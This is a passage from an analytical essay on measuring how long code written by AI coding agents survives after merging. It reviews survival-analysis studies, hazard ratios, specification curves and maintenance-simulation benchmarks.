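Researchers can estimate the hazard directly when they have an outcome at every step. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. Their agents could take the smaller reward at any of 20 steps, and taking it ended the run. The event is a decision to stop waiting, which the rules allowed, so it isn't an error in the usual sense.

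They ran eight older models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, 84,540 times in all. The 64 conditions varied the agent's assigned age, its desire for marshmallows, whether it could see other agents' actions, and whether it had to question itself before acting. On average, agents took the early reward in 17.6% of runs. The hazard was 6.2% at the first step and averaged about 0.7% a step afterwards.

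The runs differed greatly, so this pattern need not mean that each agent settled down after a shaky start. Compared with agents told to act as adults, the odds of stopping at a given step were 8.65 times as high for those told to act as children and 5.60 times as high for those told to act as seniors. Being able to see other agents made no measurable difference. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed the personas, the early spike shrank and the hazard became flatter, so at least part of the spike came from instructions that made some runs likely to end at once.

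Selection can't explain the second rise in hazard that Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had near the end, between about steps 14 and 19. A mixture of runs with constant hazards can only produce a falling group hazard, so some of those runs must have become more likely to stop.

### From a run to a delivered output

The argument about mixtures also applies to merged code. Here a study can follow the same output as it ages, so it doesn't have to compare short tasks with long ones. A remaining problem is that most studies record only one failure per output.

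Installing the same function at several companies is the closest thing to repeating a run. If the function's hazard is constant at each company, two copies should both last 12 months as often as one copy lasts 24. This test works only if the copies fail independently once the function's quality is accounted for. In practice, one faulty library update may break every copy on the same day, and the first bug report may lead to a fix everywhere. It is easier to compare outputs that share a known source of risk, as stratified models do when they give each project its own baseline hazard. If the hazard flattens within such groups, differences between the groups explain part of the fall. If the hazard still falls within them, the outputs may be maturing, or they may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

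A k of 0.6 fitted to METR's tasks gives no reason to expect the same shape for merged code, because the hazard changes for different reasons. During a run, an agent keeps making decisions, so it can add new mistakes or correct old ones. Delivered code stays the same until somebody edits it, and its hazard changes because people use it differently or alter the software around it. An agent that can work for hours without failing may still write functions that break in month four.

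## What studies of merged agent code have found

Many software engineers suspect that projects merge agent code quickly and discard it soon afterwards. Rahman and colleagues call this the "disposable code" hypothesis, and they tested it after GitClear reported rising two-week churn. Five other teams have also tracked agent code after it was merged, and the findings seem to conflict. Depending on the paper, agent code lasts longer than human code, lasts about as long, or needs attention sooner.

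### Two versions of one study

The first version of *Will It Survive?*, from January 2026, rejected the hypothesis. Rahman and colleagues reported a hazard ratio of 0.842 for agent code relative to human code, with an interval from 0.833 to 0.852. By the end of 2025, developers had modified 53.9% of the agent lines and 69.3% of the human ones. (The abstract puts the gap at 15.8 percentage points, but these figures differ by 15.4. The 15.8 looks like the percentage reduction in hazard, since 1 − 0.842 is 0.158.) Devin was the only agent whose lines were modified at a higher rate than human lines, at 71.7%. The other four agents ranged from 38.7% for Cursor to 48.6% for Copilot.

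In November the team replaced most of the design.

| | January version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort | 5,171 PRs in 201 repositories | 2,802 PRs in 215 repositories |
| Lines followed | 210,184 | 854,139, with 648,959 in the main analysis |
| Comparison | All repositories together | Within each repository |
| What counts once | Each line | Each PR |
| Agent lines modified | 53.9% | 28.0% |
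| Human lines modified | 69.3% | 34.5% |
| Hazard ratio, all agents | 0.842 | 0.83 |

The two hazard ratios match mostly by luck, so they are weak evidence of a successful replication. The November figure combines 0.76 for the supervised assistants with 0.95 for Devin, and only the 0.76 differs significantly from 1. If each line counts once, as in January, the November ratio is 0.91 (0.80 for the assistants and 1.06 for Devin), and none of the three differs significantly from 1. The January paper does not mention clustering, and its interval is about as narrow as expected if every line were an independent observation.

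The modification rates fell by half, probably because the tracker changed. The January version identified a line by its content and line number, and it reported a modification rate of 69.3% for human code. That is close to the 64.5% that line-number tracking gave when the team later compared trackers. In that comparison, about two in three of the modifications recorded by line-number tracking had never happened.

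The November version also leaves out vendored code, which is third-party code copied into a project, and generated code, which a tool writes. When a project rebuilds a bundled file, every line in it can change at once, whoever submitted it. Such code made up 34.1% of the human lines but under 4% of the agent lines, and most of it was in a single file. Including it raises the share of human lines modified from 30.1% to 50.3%, with each line counted once. In their later paper, Rahman and colleagues report that a comparison across repositories gives hazard ratios of 0.38 for the assistants and 0.39 for Devin with these files, and about 0.9 for both without them. Keeping the files could therefore make agent code appear to last far longer than human code only because a few projects had rebuilt their bundles.

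If the assistants' code really does last longer, the two versions give nearly opposite explanations, neglect and care. In January, Rahman and colleagues suggested that nobody touches agent code because it has no clear owner and developers avoid changing code they did not write. In November, they suggested that a developer who starts a Copilot or Codex task and reviews the result feels responsible for the code, which may then need fewer changes. They did not measure ownership, so their data cannot show which explanation is right.

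### Similar averages, very different projects

Xia and Miller also compared agent and human lines within repositories. Their overall hazard ratio is 1.11, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.45, so projects could be modifying agent lines at a rate anywhere from 15% lower to 45% higher than human lines. At the end, 75.8% of agent lines and 65.6% of human lines were unmodified, but the agent lines were younger on average and had less time to change.

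Projects varied widely around this average. Xia and Miller estimated a separate hazard ratio for each of 177 projects and report an I² of 100%. I² is the share of the variation between estimates that sampling error can't explain. The reported figure is probably too high, because they don't describe any adjustment for lines that belong to the same commit or PR. Without one, each project's estimate looks more precise than it is. Still, projects in the AIDev data also differed enormously, so some of the spread must be real.

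Xia and Miller tested six project characteristics to explain why the hazard ratio varies between projects. Only the share of PRs merged without any code review had a significant association. The hazard ratio in a project that reviews nothing would be 1.75 times the ratio in one that reviews everything (interval 1.01 to 3.04). An increase of 10 percentage points in the unreviewed share corresponds to a hazard ratio about 6% higher (1.75^0.1 ≈ 1.06). This is weak support for the idea that reviewers catch poor agent code before it is merged. The interval barely excludes 1, Xia and Miller chose the six characteristics after exploring the data, and all six together explain only 6% of the variation. The outcome also includes any modification, not just bug fixes.

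Xia and Miller also report that the result for limited testing is in the same direction but not statistically significant. Their table seems to contradict that direction. They expected agent code to do better in projects where tests make up more of the changed files, but the estimate of 1.90 (interval 0.85 to 4.26) means it did worse.

Xia and Miller also followed each repository month by month. When agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher at the end of a month, the odds that a commit in the next month was a fix were about 8% higher. In a project where 25% of commits are fixes, that would mean a rise to 26.5%. The association is just as strong among commits by people, so agents fixing their own code can't fully explain it. The model adjusts for each project's usual share of fixes and for the number of commits, but Xia and Miller list no adjustment for calendar month.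 If agent code and bug fixing both grew over the year for unrelated reasons, the model could show the same association.

The study also compared agent and human commits using a measure that doesn't depend on anyone noticing a failure. It ran two scanners on the files in each commit, before and after the change, and counted the new warnings. Per changed line, agent commits introduced 1.14 times as many warnings as human commits from Semgrep, which looks for security weaknesses in source code, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. For OSV-Scanner, which looks for dependencies with known vulnerabilities, the ratios were 1.10 and 1.15. All four differences were statistically significant. But a warning may be a false alarm, and the hazard of a later security fix did not differ significantly between agent and human lines.

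*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found the opposite on security. It compared 37,623 PRs from five agents with a matched human baseline, using code from December 2024 to July 2025. Agent code had lower odds of containing a "security smell", a pattern that often signals a weakness (odds ratio 0.63), mainly because agents less often wrote passwords or keys directly into the code or executed text as a program. Kraishan looked for different patterns than Xia and Miller did, in code from different months, so both results may be right.

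### Commits, files and pull requests

The other studies follow larger units than a line. According to Rahman and colleagues, Popescu and colleagues took the first commit of each PR and checked whether all its added lines were unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits stayed fully intact more often than those of any of the five agents, though the effects were small. The test is strict, because one edited line fails a commit of any size. It also covers only the first weeks, when agent code has no advantage in the AIDev data either.

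Kraishan measured churn as the number of commits that touched a PR's most-changed file within 90 days, divided by the number of lines the PR changed. Claude Code had the lowest churn, Copilot and Cursor were also below the human level, and Codex and Devin matched it. Dividing by PR size favours agents that write long PRs, since the same number of follow-up commits gives them a lower score. Projects reverted Devin's PRs more often than human ones.

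In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Shirai and colleagues (2026) followed whole files for six months. Of 1,543 later commits to files that agents had created, 21.8% added features and 11.7% fixed bugs. For 1,695 commits to human-created files, the shares were 15.1% and 16.8%. These results may not contradict Xia and Miller's finding that agent code gets more corrective work, because a file that attracts many new features will have a lower share of fixes even if it has just as many bugs. A later commit to a file also may not change the lines the agent wrote.

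Takerngsaksiri and colleagues asked whether a PR needed a follow-up fix, meaning a later PR within 30 days that edited the same file and that they had verified as a fix. By Rahman and colleagues' account, 3.68% of agent PRs needed one, compared with 2.34% of human PRs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues combined the results from 218 repositories with the Mantel-Haenszel method, which compares agent and human PRs inside each repository before pooling:

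OR = Σ(aᵢdᵢ/nᵢ) / Σ(bᵢcᵢ/nᵢ).

Pooled across repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent PRs as for human PRs. This is the clearest evidence against agent code in any of these studies, because the outcome is a confirmed repair and PRs are compared within the same project. The absolute difference is small, at about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 PRs.

### Every combination of choices

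Each of these designs is reasonable, and a reader can't tell whether the teams disagree about the agents or only about how to measure them. To avoid relying on a single design, Rahman and colleagues drew a specification curve. This involves listing the choices a competent analyst could defend, running the analysis under every combination of them, and showing all the results in order of size.

They combined five sets of lines, three units, two definitions of a modification, and comparisons across or within repositories, which makes 60 combinations for each group of agents. The sets of lines differ in the tracker, in whether they include vendored code, and in whether the study samples lines from each PR. Sixteen combinations are impossible to build, such as those that apply the syntax-tree definition to blocks of lines, so 44 each remain for the supervised assistants and Devin. This table counts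 the verdicts, with standard errors clustered by repository.

| Code from | Comparison | Lasts longer than human code | No significant difference | Modified sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised assistants | Across repositories | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Supervised assistants | Within repositories | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Devin | Across repositories | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Devin | Within repositories | 0 | 22 | 0 |

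The 88 analyses reuse the same code, so the 24 verdicts favouring the assistants are far from independent. To estimate how many verdicts chance would produce, Rahman and colleagues shuffled the labels "agent" and "human" among the PRs 500 times and repeated the analyses each time. Shuffling keeps the huge PRs and the busy repositories as they are but breaks any link between who wrote the code and what happened to it. For within-repository comparisons, they shuffled labels only inside each repository.

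Fewer than 1% of the label shuffles produced as many "lasts longer" verdicts for the assistants as the real labels did, in either kind of comparison. For Devin, about a third of the shuffles produced at least three "modified sooner" verdicts. Treating lines as independent raises Devin's count of these verdicts to 15 of 22, but nearly 9% of the shuffles also reached that count.

The assistants' code probably lasts longer than human code in these repositories. The evidence comes mostly from Copilot, whose lines have a hazard ratio of 0.65 (interval 0.46 to 0.95) in the 53 repositories where they can be compared with human lines. Codex has a ratio of 0.83, with an interval that includes 1. Cursor and Claude Code can be compared with human code in only 16 and 13 repositories, and Claude Code's interval runs from 0.14 to 1.95.

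The result also depends on what counts as a modification. If every change to a line counts, the assistants' within-repository ratio is 0.81 and not significant. If only changes to the code's structure count, it is 0.72, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.92. One explanation is that reformatting and renaming, which are poor indicators of quality, obscure the difference.

It is not known whether Devin's code has a different hazard from human code. The 31 repositories that contain both are enough to reliably detect only a difference of roughly threefold or more, so twenty-two findings of "no difference" do not rule out a smaller one.

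A specification curve also has a weakness, because it counts every design equally. Some of the 88 designs use line-number tracking, which the team's own check had discredited, and 32 include vendored code, so the tally depends partly on how many doubtful designs it includes.

But leaving out those 32 analyses changes little. Of the remaining 28 for the assistants, 15 are favourable to agent code and one is unfavourable to it. Of the 28 for Devin, 27 find no difference and one finds that projects modify its code sooner.

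### Five designs on one dataset

Rahman and colleagues then applied the other teams' designs to the AIDev data, as closely as the data allowed.

| Design | Original result | Result on the AIDev data |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller: lines, within repositories | HR 1.11 for any modification, 1.49 for corrective work | HR 0.92 for any modification, 0.68 or 1.37 for corrective work |
| Popescu and colleagues: up to three weeks | Human commits stay intact more often than any agent's | Lines unmodified at three weeks: Cursor 77.2%, Claude Code 81.8%, Devin 88.6%, people 91.7%, Codex 93.2%, Copilot 96.1% |
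| Sawada and colleagues: files, six months | People make 83% of later commits to agent files | People make 88% |
| Kraishan: most-changed file, 90 days | No agent has more churn than people | Codex and Copilot slightly below people, the other three slightly above |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues: PRs, 30 days | Odds ratio 1.62 for a verified fix | Odds ratio 0.86 for any modification |

The two corrective ratios in the first row come from the same lines and the same model, and differ only in how commits were labelled. Agent code seems to need less corrective work than human code when keyword rules label the commits (0.68), and more when language models do (1.37). Neither result is significant. The 1.37 deserves more weight because the language models' labels matched human labels far better than the keyword labels did, and because it is close to Xia and Miller's 1.49.

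Re-running the designs of Popescu and colleagues and of Kraishan with comparisons within repositories removes nearly all the differences between agent and human code. The exception is Copilot, whose lines last longer than human lines in the re-run of the Popescu design.

Rahman and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that a single choice changes the headline result of each of the five designs. People do most of the maintenance under every choice Rahman and colleagues tried, so the result of Sawada and colleagues stands. The AIDev re-run doesn't test the odds ratio of 1.62, because it counts any modification, not only verified fixes.

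Whether agent code needs more bug fixes than human code is still an open question. Xia and Miller, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, both found that it does, though they used different units and measured different outcomes. In the AIDev data, about a quarter of the commits that modify code fix a defect, whether an agent or a person wrote that code. These findings can all be true, because the share of commits doesn't measure how many lines each fix changes or how soon it comes. A modest excess of fixes in agent code is plausible, but a large one would be hard to reconcile with these data.

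### Who does the later maintenance

Two research teams have measured who does the later work on agent-written code. Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83.2% of the later commits to agent-created files. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote a PR also made 69.6% of the follow-up fixes.

Much of the disagreement may come from the teams using different denominators, which could give them different figures for the same project. For example, suppose 10 of 100 follow-up PRs to an agent's work fix defects. If the agent makes 7 of those fixes and 10 of the other 90 changes, it has made 70% of the fixes but 17% of all the follow-up changes.

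The limited AIDev data fit this reading. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agent code, compared with 96.9% for human code. Counting follow-up PRs within 30 days, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did, raises the agents' share to 25.5% for Devin's code and 13.3% for the assistants'. The agents' share stayed below 38% under every unit and time window they tried. Agent follow-ups nearly always came from the agent that had written the code. For example, Devin made all 71 of the agent follow-ups to its own PRs. The re-run could not separate verified fixes from other changes, so it doesn't show whether agents make most of the fixes.

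Xia and Miller report a much larger role for agents, whose commits made nearly half of the changes that ended agent-written lines. They count a commit as agent work if its message credits an agent as co-author, and Claude Code adds this credit by default when a developer has it commit changes. This rule probably explains little of the difference, because applying a similar one to the AIDev data lowers the human share only from 87.7% to 83.7%. The choice of projects and the study period are more likely explanations. Xia and Miller selected repositories with sustained agent activity and followed them until May 2026, five months longer than Rahman and colleagues did. If the study period explains the difference, agents are doing more of the maintenance on their own code, though a person may still be directing each commit.

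### From the agents of 2025 to those of late 2026

None of the study designs supports the strong version of the disposable-code hypothesis. Even Cursor, which did worst in the three-week comparison, still had more than three-quarters of its lines unmodified after three weeks. In the full AIDev data, developers had modified only about a fifth of agent lines by the end of 2025. Code from the supervised assistants had a hazard ratio below 1 in 42 of 44 analyses.

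These results describe agent versions that teams have largely stopped using. Every AIDev PR dates from before August 2025, and Kraishan's sample ends in July 2025. Xia and Miller include code from 2026, but that code had the shortest follow-up, and they group all agents under one label. Devin is the only autonomous agent in the AIDev data, and others have since overtaken it on GitHub. Rahman and colleagues counted about 76,000 merged PRs from Google's Jules account and 11,000 from Kiro's in the first half of 2026.

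Code from better models may not last longer, even though those models should make fewer mistakes. Teams may give them harder tasks or review their work less, and the association with unreviewed merges, though weak, is some reason to worry about less review. Projects may also discard sound code that they would once have kept if an agent can rewrite a module in an afternoon. Survival until any modification would then fall with no loss of quality.

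The human baseline is also changing. Human groups include code written with undisclosed AI help, which pulls hazard ratios towards 1. Xia and Miller cite Google's statement that generative AI produces 75% of its new code, so this undisclosed help is probably growing.

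## Forecasting late failures and making them appear early

Someone deciding today whether to rely on an agent's code can't wait a year for a survival curve. They can instead predict late failures from information available at delivery, such as the text of the code and the history of the file it goes into. They can also put the code through months' worth of simulated maintenance in a few hours and see whether it breaks.

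### Scoring a prediction

A prediction model usually gives each output a risk score. AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores separate outputs that had the event from those that didn't. It is the probability that a randomly chosen output with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Concordance applies the same idea to lifetimes. Among pairs of outputs where we know which one failed first, it measures how often that one had the higher score. Censoring makes some pairs unusable, as in this example.

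| Output | What happened | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| A | failed on day 10 | 0.6 |
| B | failed on day 40 | 0.7 |
| C | still working when the study ended on day 60 | 0.2 |
| D | lost from view on day 20 | 0.3 |

A failed before the other three, and B failed before C, which makes four usable pairs. D can't be compared with B or C, because D may have failed on day 21 or not at all. The scores rank every usable pair correctly except A and B, so the concordance is 3/4, or 0.75.

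Both measures judge only the ranking. A model that doubled every risk would score just as well, although its forecasts would be badly wrong.

### Busy files and throwaway lines

Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which of 6,661 files changed by agent PRs a later commit would change again before the end of 2025. Models that used words in the code, such as variable names, reached an AUC of 0.70. A simple regression on the file's size and its number of changes in the three months before the PR reached 0.78. That change count mostly reflects how often the file is edited, and it can't measure the quality of the agent's code because it predates that code.

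An AUC of 0.78 is also less useful here than it sounds. Later commits touched 79.7% of the files, so a maintainer who flagged every file would be right about 80% of the time. The word-based models were also of limited use for finding the lines that would change. Developers later modified 36.7% of the lines that the model ranked in the top tenth of each file, compared with 30.1% of randomly chosen lines and 39.7% of the longest lines.

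It was harder still to predict whether the first modification would come within a day, a week, a month or later. Rahman and colleagues scored the models by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each period with equal weight. F1 combines precision (the share of files assigned to a period that belong there) with recall (the share of files belonging there that the model identified). The best models scored 0.31, against 0.25 for random guessing. Even this test was too easy because it left out files that were never modified, which nobody can identify at the merge.

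Gurov gave his models up to 196 variables describing each line, its commit, its file, its author and its project. Within projects, the models ranked local revisions (small edits) with a concordance of 0.71. Concordance was only about 0.55 for removals, and between 0.54 and 0.57 for every definition of the event that included them. It is hard to predict from the line itself when a project will drop the feature around it. In an earlier analysis, Gurov counted every deletion as the same event and wrongly concluded that nothing known when a line was written could predict what would happen to it.

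### Training and test lines from the same commit

To test a prediction model fairly, researchers have to keep the test outcomes out of its training data. Gurov's first classifier, which predicted whether a line would die within ninety days, had an AUC of 0.92, and he didn't believe it. He then changed only how he separated training data from test data.

| How Gurov separated the lines | Concordance for removal |
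|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| By directory, or by the commit that added them | about 0.75 |
| By time, training on earlier lines only | 0.72 |

Splitting by file lets information about the test outcomes leak into the training data, even though every feature describes the line when it was added. One commit often adds lines to several files, and those lines tend to have similar outcomes. If a model learns from one file that a commit's lines soon disappeared, it can recognise lines from the same commit in another file and predict the same for them. In real use, the model can't do this for a new commit, because the outcomes of that commit's lines aren't known yet.

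The concordance of 0.72 still overstates the model's performance. It comes from the best of five test periods, which ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, and a model can score higher by identifying which projects were removing a lot of code. When Gurov compared only lines within the same project in that period, concordance was 0.71 with the split by file and 0.61 with the split by time. Concordance for local revision fell less, by about 0.06 in the overall comparison.

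A ranking can also be accurate but useless if it flags lines that developers could find without a model. In a draft, Gurov reported that developers had revised 80% of the forty lines with the highest predicted risk, compared with 15% of forty random lines. When he read the forty high-risk lines, he found that 37 were leftover debugging output, overlong lines, long import and export lists or version constants. He then excluded such cases and ranked lines within each project. Developers had revised 49% of the top 1% within a year, which was 2.3 times the base rate of 21% for all lines left after the exclusions. Picking the lines whose commit had added the fewest lines to the file gave 1.7 times the base rate.

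These models predict edits, and most edits don't fix defects. A team could use them to guess where the next changes will be, but not to tell which agent writes code that fails less.

### Giving the next agent the same task twice

A simulation can test the code itself. But a later task may fail because it is hard or because the earlier code is bad, so researchers need to run the same task on two versions of the earlier code to tell which.

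Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* with a framework called CodeThread. They start from a benchmark task in which an agent must resolve an issue in an existing project. They delete the bodies of the relevant functions and have an agent rewrite them from a description. They keep a rewrite only if it passes all the tests that the original code passed and doesn't already resolve the issue. The same agent then tries to resolve the issue twice, once with the agent-written functions and once with the human originals.

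The study covered 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks and four models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Agents succeeded less often on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gap was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark with many multi-file tasks. In 454 cases only one of the two attempts succeeded, and 64.3% of those successes were on human code, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The human code may have had an unfair advantage because it comes from public projects that could have been in the models' training data.

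Changes to how a function checks its inputs or handles errors were a better clue to the gap than the length and complexity of the rewritten functions, which did not explain it. For example, the agent's version might quietly return an empty value where the human version raises an error. The existing tests still pass after such a change, but code written later may depend on the old behaviour. When the agent had made such a change, the odds that only the attempt on human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high. Patel and colleagues could trace the failing test to such a change in only about a fifth of the cases they examined, so most of the failures remain unexplained.

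*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a longer simulation called SWE-Maintain, with 100 sequences of three real maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. After each attempt, the benchmark also runs the hidden tests of all the earlier tasks. Pan and colleagues first replayed the developers' changes to check that these tests can all pass together, so when an earlier test fails on the agent's version, the agent's code is responsible.

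Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts. This table shows how often an agent solved the new task and passed all the earlier tests.

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

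Most of the loss comes from existing defects that the agent didn't repair. The average loss falls from 14.0 points to 5.6 if only the new task counts. When the agent's earlier code passed its tests, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code. The difference was 2.3 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 5.5, so any disadvantage is probably small.

That last result is hard to reconcile with CodeThread, where the agent's code had also passed the existing tests but still did worse. CodeThread used older models, which may explain some of the disagreement. Its second task also always depends on the rewritten functions, whereas 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain are functionally independent of the earlier ones. SWE-Maintain's changes are also small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' version. I would not conclude from either study alone whether working agent code is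 harder to build on.

One sequence in SWE-Maintain shows a late failure happening in fast motion. An agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, where a function called `xrange` no longer exists. The developers had defined a replacement for the whole module. The agent changed only the places that the task exercised, and its code passed the tests of the first two tasks. By the third task, the project had gained new code that used `xrange`, and 8 of 10 tests failed. (The comparison is a little harsh on the agent, because the new code came from a project in which the replacement existed. A developer working on the agent's version would probably have noticed the missing name at once.)

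### Counting tasks instead of days

With longer sequences, the number of later tasks can serve as the clock. S(k) is then the share of sequences in which everything still works after k tasks, and the hazard is the chance of a first failure at the next task. This clock stops while a project is dormant, which removes one of the problems with calendar days.

SWE-Maintain already reports the restricted mean on this clock as "average maintained events", the mean number of tasks, out of three, completed before the first failure. It equals S(1) + S(2) + S(3). The best result was 1.05, for the agent OpenHands with GPT-5.6-Luna. It completed the first task in 52% of sequences and all three in 24%, so S(2) = 1.05 − 0.52 − 0.24 = 0.29.

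| Task | Still without a failure | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.17 |

The hazard probably falls because the easier sequences are the ones that reach the third task.

In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed ten agents as they extended 73 software features through two to ten stages each. The agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time. When they had passed all earlier stages, they passed the next one 70.1% of the time, with no downward trend at later stages. At those rates, they would pass every stage of 15% of five-stage features (0.627 × 0.701⁴), but they completed only 1.5% of the features with five or more stages. Longer features may be harder from the start, and a final test of the whole feature also catches failures that the stage tests miss. A per-task hazard measured on short sequences is therefore a poor guide to long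 ones.

The other benchmarks of this kind also show steep declines.

- In Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, nine models worked through 69 tasks of 5 to 15 large steps. The share of runs without a failure so far fell from 34.9% in the first fifth of the steps to 9.0% in the last.
- Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, used 36 problems with 196 checkpoints. The best agent passed all the new tests at 28.1% of the checkpoints, but only 14.8% if the tests from earlier checkpoints also had to pass.
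- Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, had agents recreate stretches of real project history that averaged 233 days and 71 commits. Most of the 20 models avoided breaking a working test in fewer than a quarter of the 100 tasks.

Much of the decline in these curves comes from failure at new work, so they can't be read simply as survival curves for delivered code. In FeatureArc, 72.9% of the failed later stages involved a defect left over from an earlier stage, and such a defect was already present at delivery. Among runs in which the new behaviour had worked at every stage, only 7.3% failed the final test of that behaviour. To measure how long an accepted output lasts, the clock should start only when the output passes its own tests, and the event should be a later failure that the output caused. Also running the new task from a reference version, as SWE-Maintain does, helps to identify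 the cause. Multi-step SWE has no such comparison, so its results mix inherited errors with the difficulty of the later steps.

The agents' own checks cannot replace hidden tests. In FeatureArc, 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, only slightly more than the 50.4% of all stages that did. After a failed stage, agents overlooked the earlier error 94.9% of the time.

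### When an early measure can stand in for a late failure

Medical researchers are also often tempted to use an early measurement, called a surrogate endpoint, in place of a slow outcome. Surrogate endpoints can be badly misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack patients because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. In a large trial that later measured deaths, more patients died on the drugs than on placebo.

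In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard. The treatment must affect both the early measure and the late outcome, and the early measure must be related to the late outcome. The demanding part is that the early measure must capture the whole effect of the treatment. For merged code, let m be the early measure and let x say whether the code came from an agent or a person. The hazard of a late failure must then satisfy

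h(t | m, x) = h(t | m).

Once we know m, knowing who wrote the code should not improve our prediction of when it will fail. Heartbeat regularity failed this test for the heart drugs, since patients with equally regular heartbeats were more likely to die if they took the drugs. Even a good predictor can fail it. Blood pressure predicts heart attacks in individuals, but two drugs that lower it equally may still differ in how many heart attacks they prevent.

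Engineers have a related method, accelerated life testing. They run a component under harsher conditions than it will meet in use and convert the results with an acceleration factor A:

S_use(t) = S_test(t/A).

Under a standard model of how heat ages electronics, with typical values, a chip at 125 °C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55 °C, so 1,000 hours at the higher temperature simulate about nine years of use at the lower one. This works only if the heat speeds up the same kind of failure that would occur in normal use. If the heat melts the casing, the test can't be used to predict how the chip would fail over those nine years.

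On present evidence, static-analysis warnings, which a program produces by inspecting code without running it, are only weakly linked to later outcomes and fall far short of Prentice's standard. Gurov found that patterns developers regard as bad practice added just 0.003 to the concordance for local revision once the model accounted for how and where a line was added. Some of the patterns were associated with fewer revisions. In SWE-Maintain, none of six properties of the agent's earlier change, including its size and complexity, predicted when it would hinder the next task, although there were only 36 such cases. Comparisons between AI and human code can also depend on the tool. In SWE-CI, 15 of the 20 models beat human code on Pylint, a style checker, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index. Xia and Miller's scanners found more warnings in agent code, but the later difference in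 security fixes was too uncertain to confirm or rule out a link. A warning about a specific vulnerability is still worth acting on, whether or not the total number of warnings predicts survival.

Two-week churn fails more directly, at least as a stand-in for later modification. The agents' advantage in the AIDev data appeared only after the first two weeks. Lines that survived those weeks all have the same churn result, so under Prentice's standard their source should no longer affect later modification, yet the hazard ratio after day 90 was 0.65. Even if merge dates explain part of that gap, a study that relied on churn would have missed it. A team would need dated bug fixes to test whether churn could stand in for later defects.

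Simulated maintenance is the most promising of the three because it exercises the code, and some of the failures it produces, like the missing `xrange`, plausibly resemble real ones. It still has serious gaps as an accelerated life test. Nobody has established an acceleration factor, so we can't say whether three simulated tasks correspond to a month or two years. The simulations also leave out some causes of failure. SWE-CI uses only stretches of history in which a project's dependencies did not change, and no simulation of this kind includes real users, rising traffic or a new tax law. Other failures are probably more common than they would be in practice, because the benchmarks hide the earlier tests from the agents. In an ordinary project, those tests would be in the repository, and a developer who broke one would usually find out before the merge.

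Some of these gaps are unusually easy to close for code, because repositories still hold the code that projects merged in 2025 and a record of what happened to it. Researchers could run simulated maintenance on the versions from the day of the merge and check whether the outputs that fail in the simulation are the ones that later needed fixes. They could then test Prentice's condition by checking whether agent and human outputs with the same simulated result had the same hazard afterwards. The simulation would have to use models that weren't trained on the later history, since they might otherwise reproduce repairs they had memorized.

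## What an evaluation should report in place of a pass rate

Until somebody validates a quick test of that kind, the way to learn how long an agent's outputs last is to track them and publish the results. The case for doing so rests on four premises, each open to dispute: failures affect users throughout an output's life, pass rates aren't enough to tell which source's outputs will fail less later, researchers can measure late failures soon enough to matter, and they can trace those failures to the output.

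### Four premises and their weak points

Users are affected by an output's failures for as long as they keep it, though they may mostly value the help they get at the time. GitHub's *Research* (2022), on its coding assistant Copilot, compared usage data with how productive developers felt. The share of suggestions they accepted tracked that feeling more closely than the number they kept. But how productive developers feel while using the tool can't reflect a bug found months later, perhaps by a colleague. GitHub now also optimises for characters that developers accept and keep because, according to its *The road to better completions*, a heavy focus on acceptance could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions.

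Comparing pass rates doesn't establish which source will fail less often later. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) mentions a sample of 567 PRs by the agent Claude Code, of which maintainers merged 83.8%, and calls it an open question whether such acceptance leads to lasting quality. Recent figures, however, suggest that the pass rate is a better guide than this section's premise implies. The merge rates below come from Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, which tracks agents on GitHub, and the reversion rates come from Greptile (2026), a company that sells an AI code reviewer.

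| Agent | PRs merged | Reversions per 1,000 merged PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 91.5% | 1.80 |
| Codex | 87.1% | 1.19 |
| Cursor | 66.4% | 3.41 |
| Devin | 61.3% | 3.50 |

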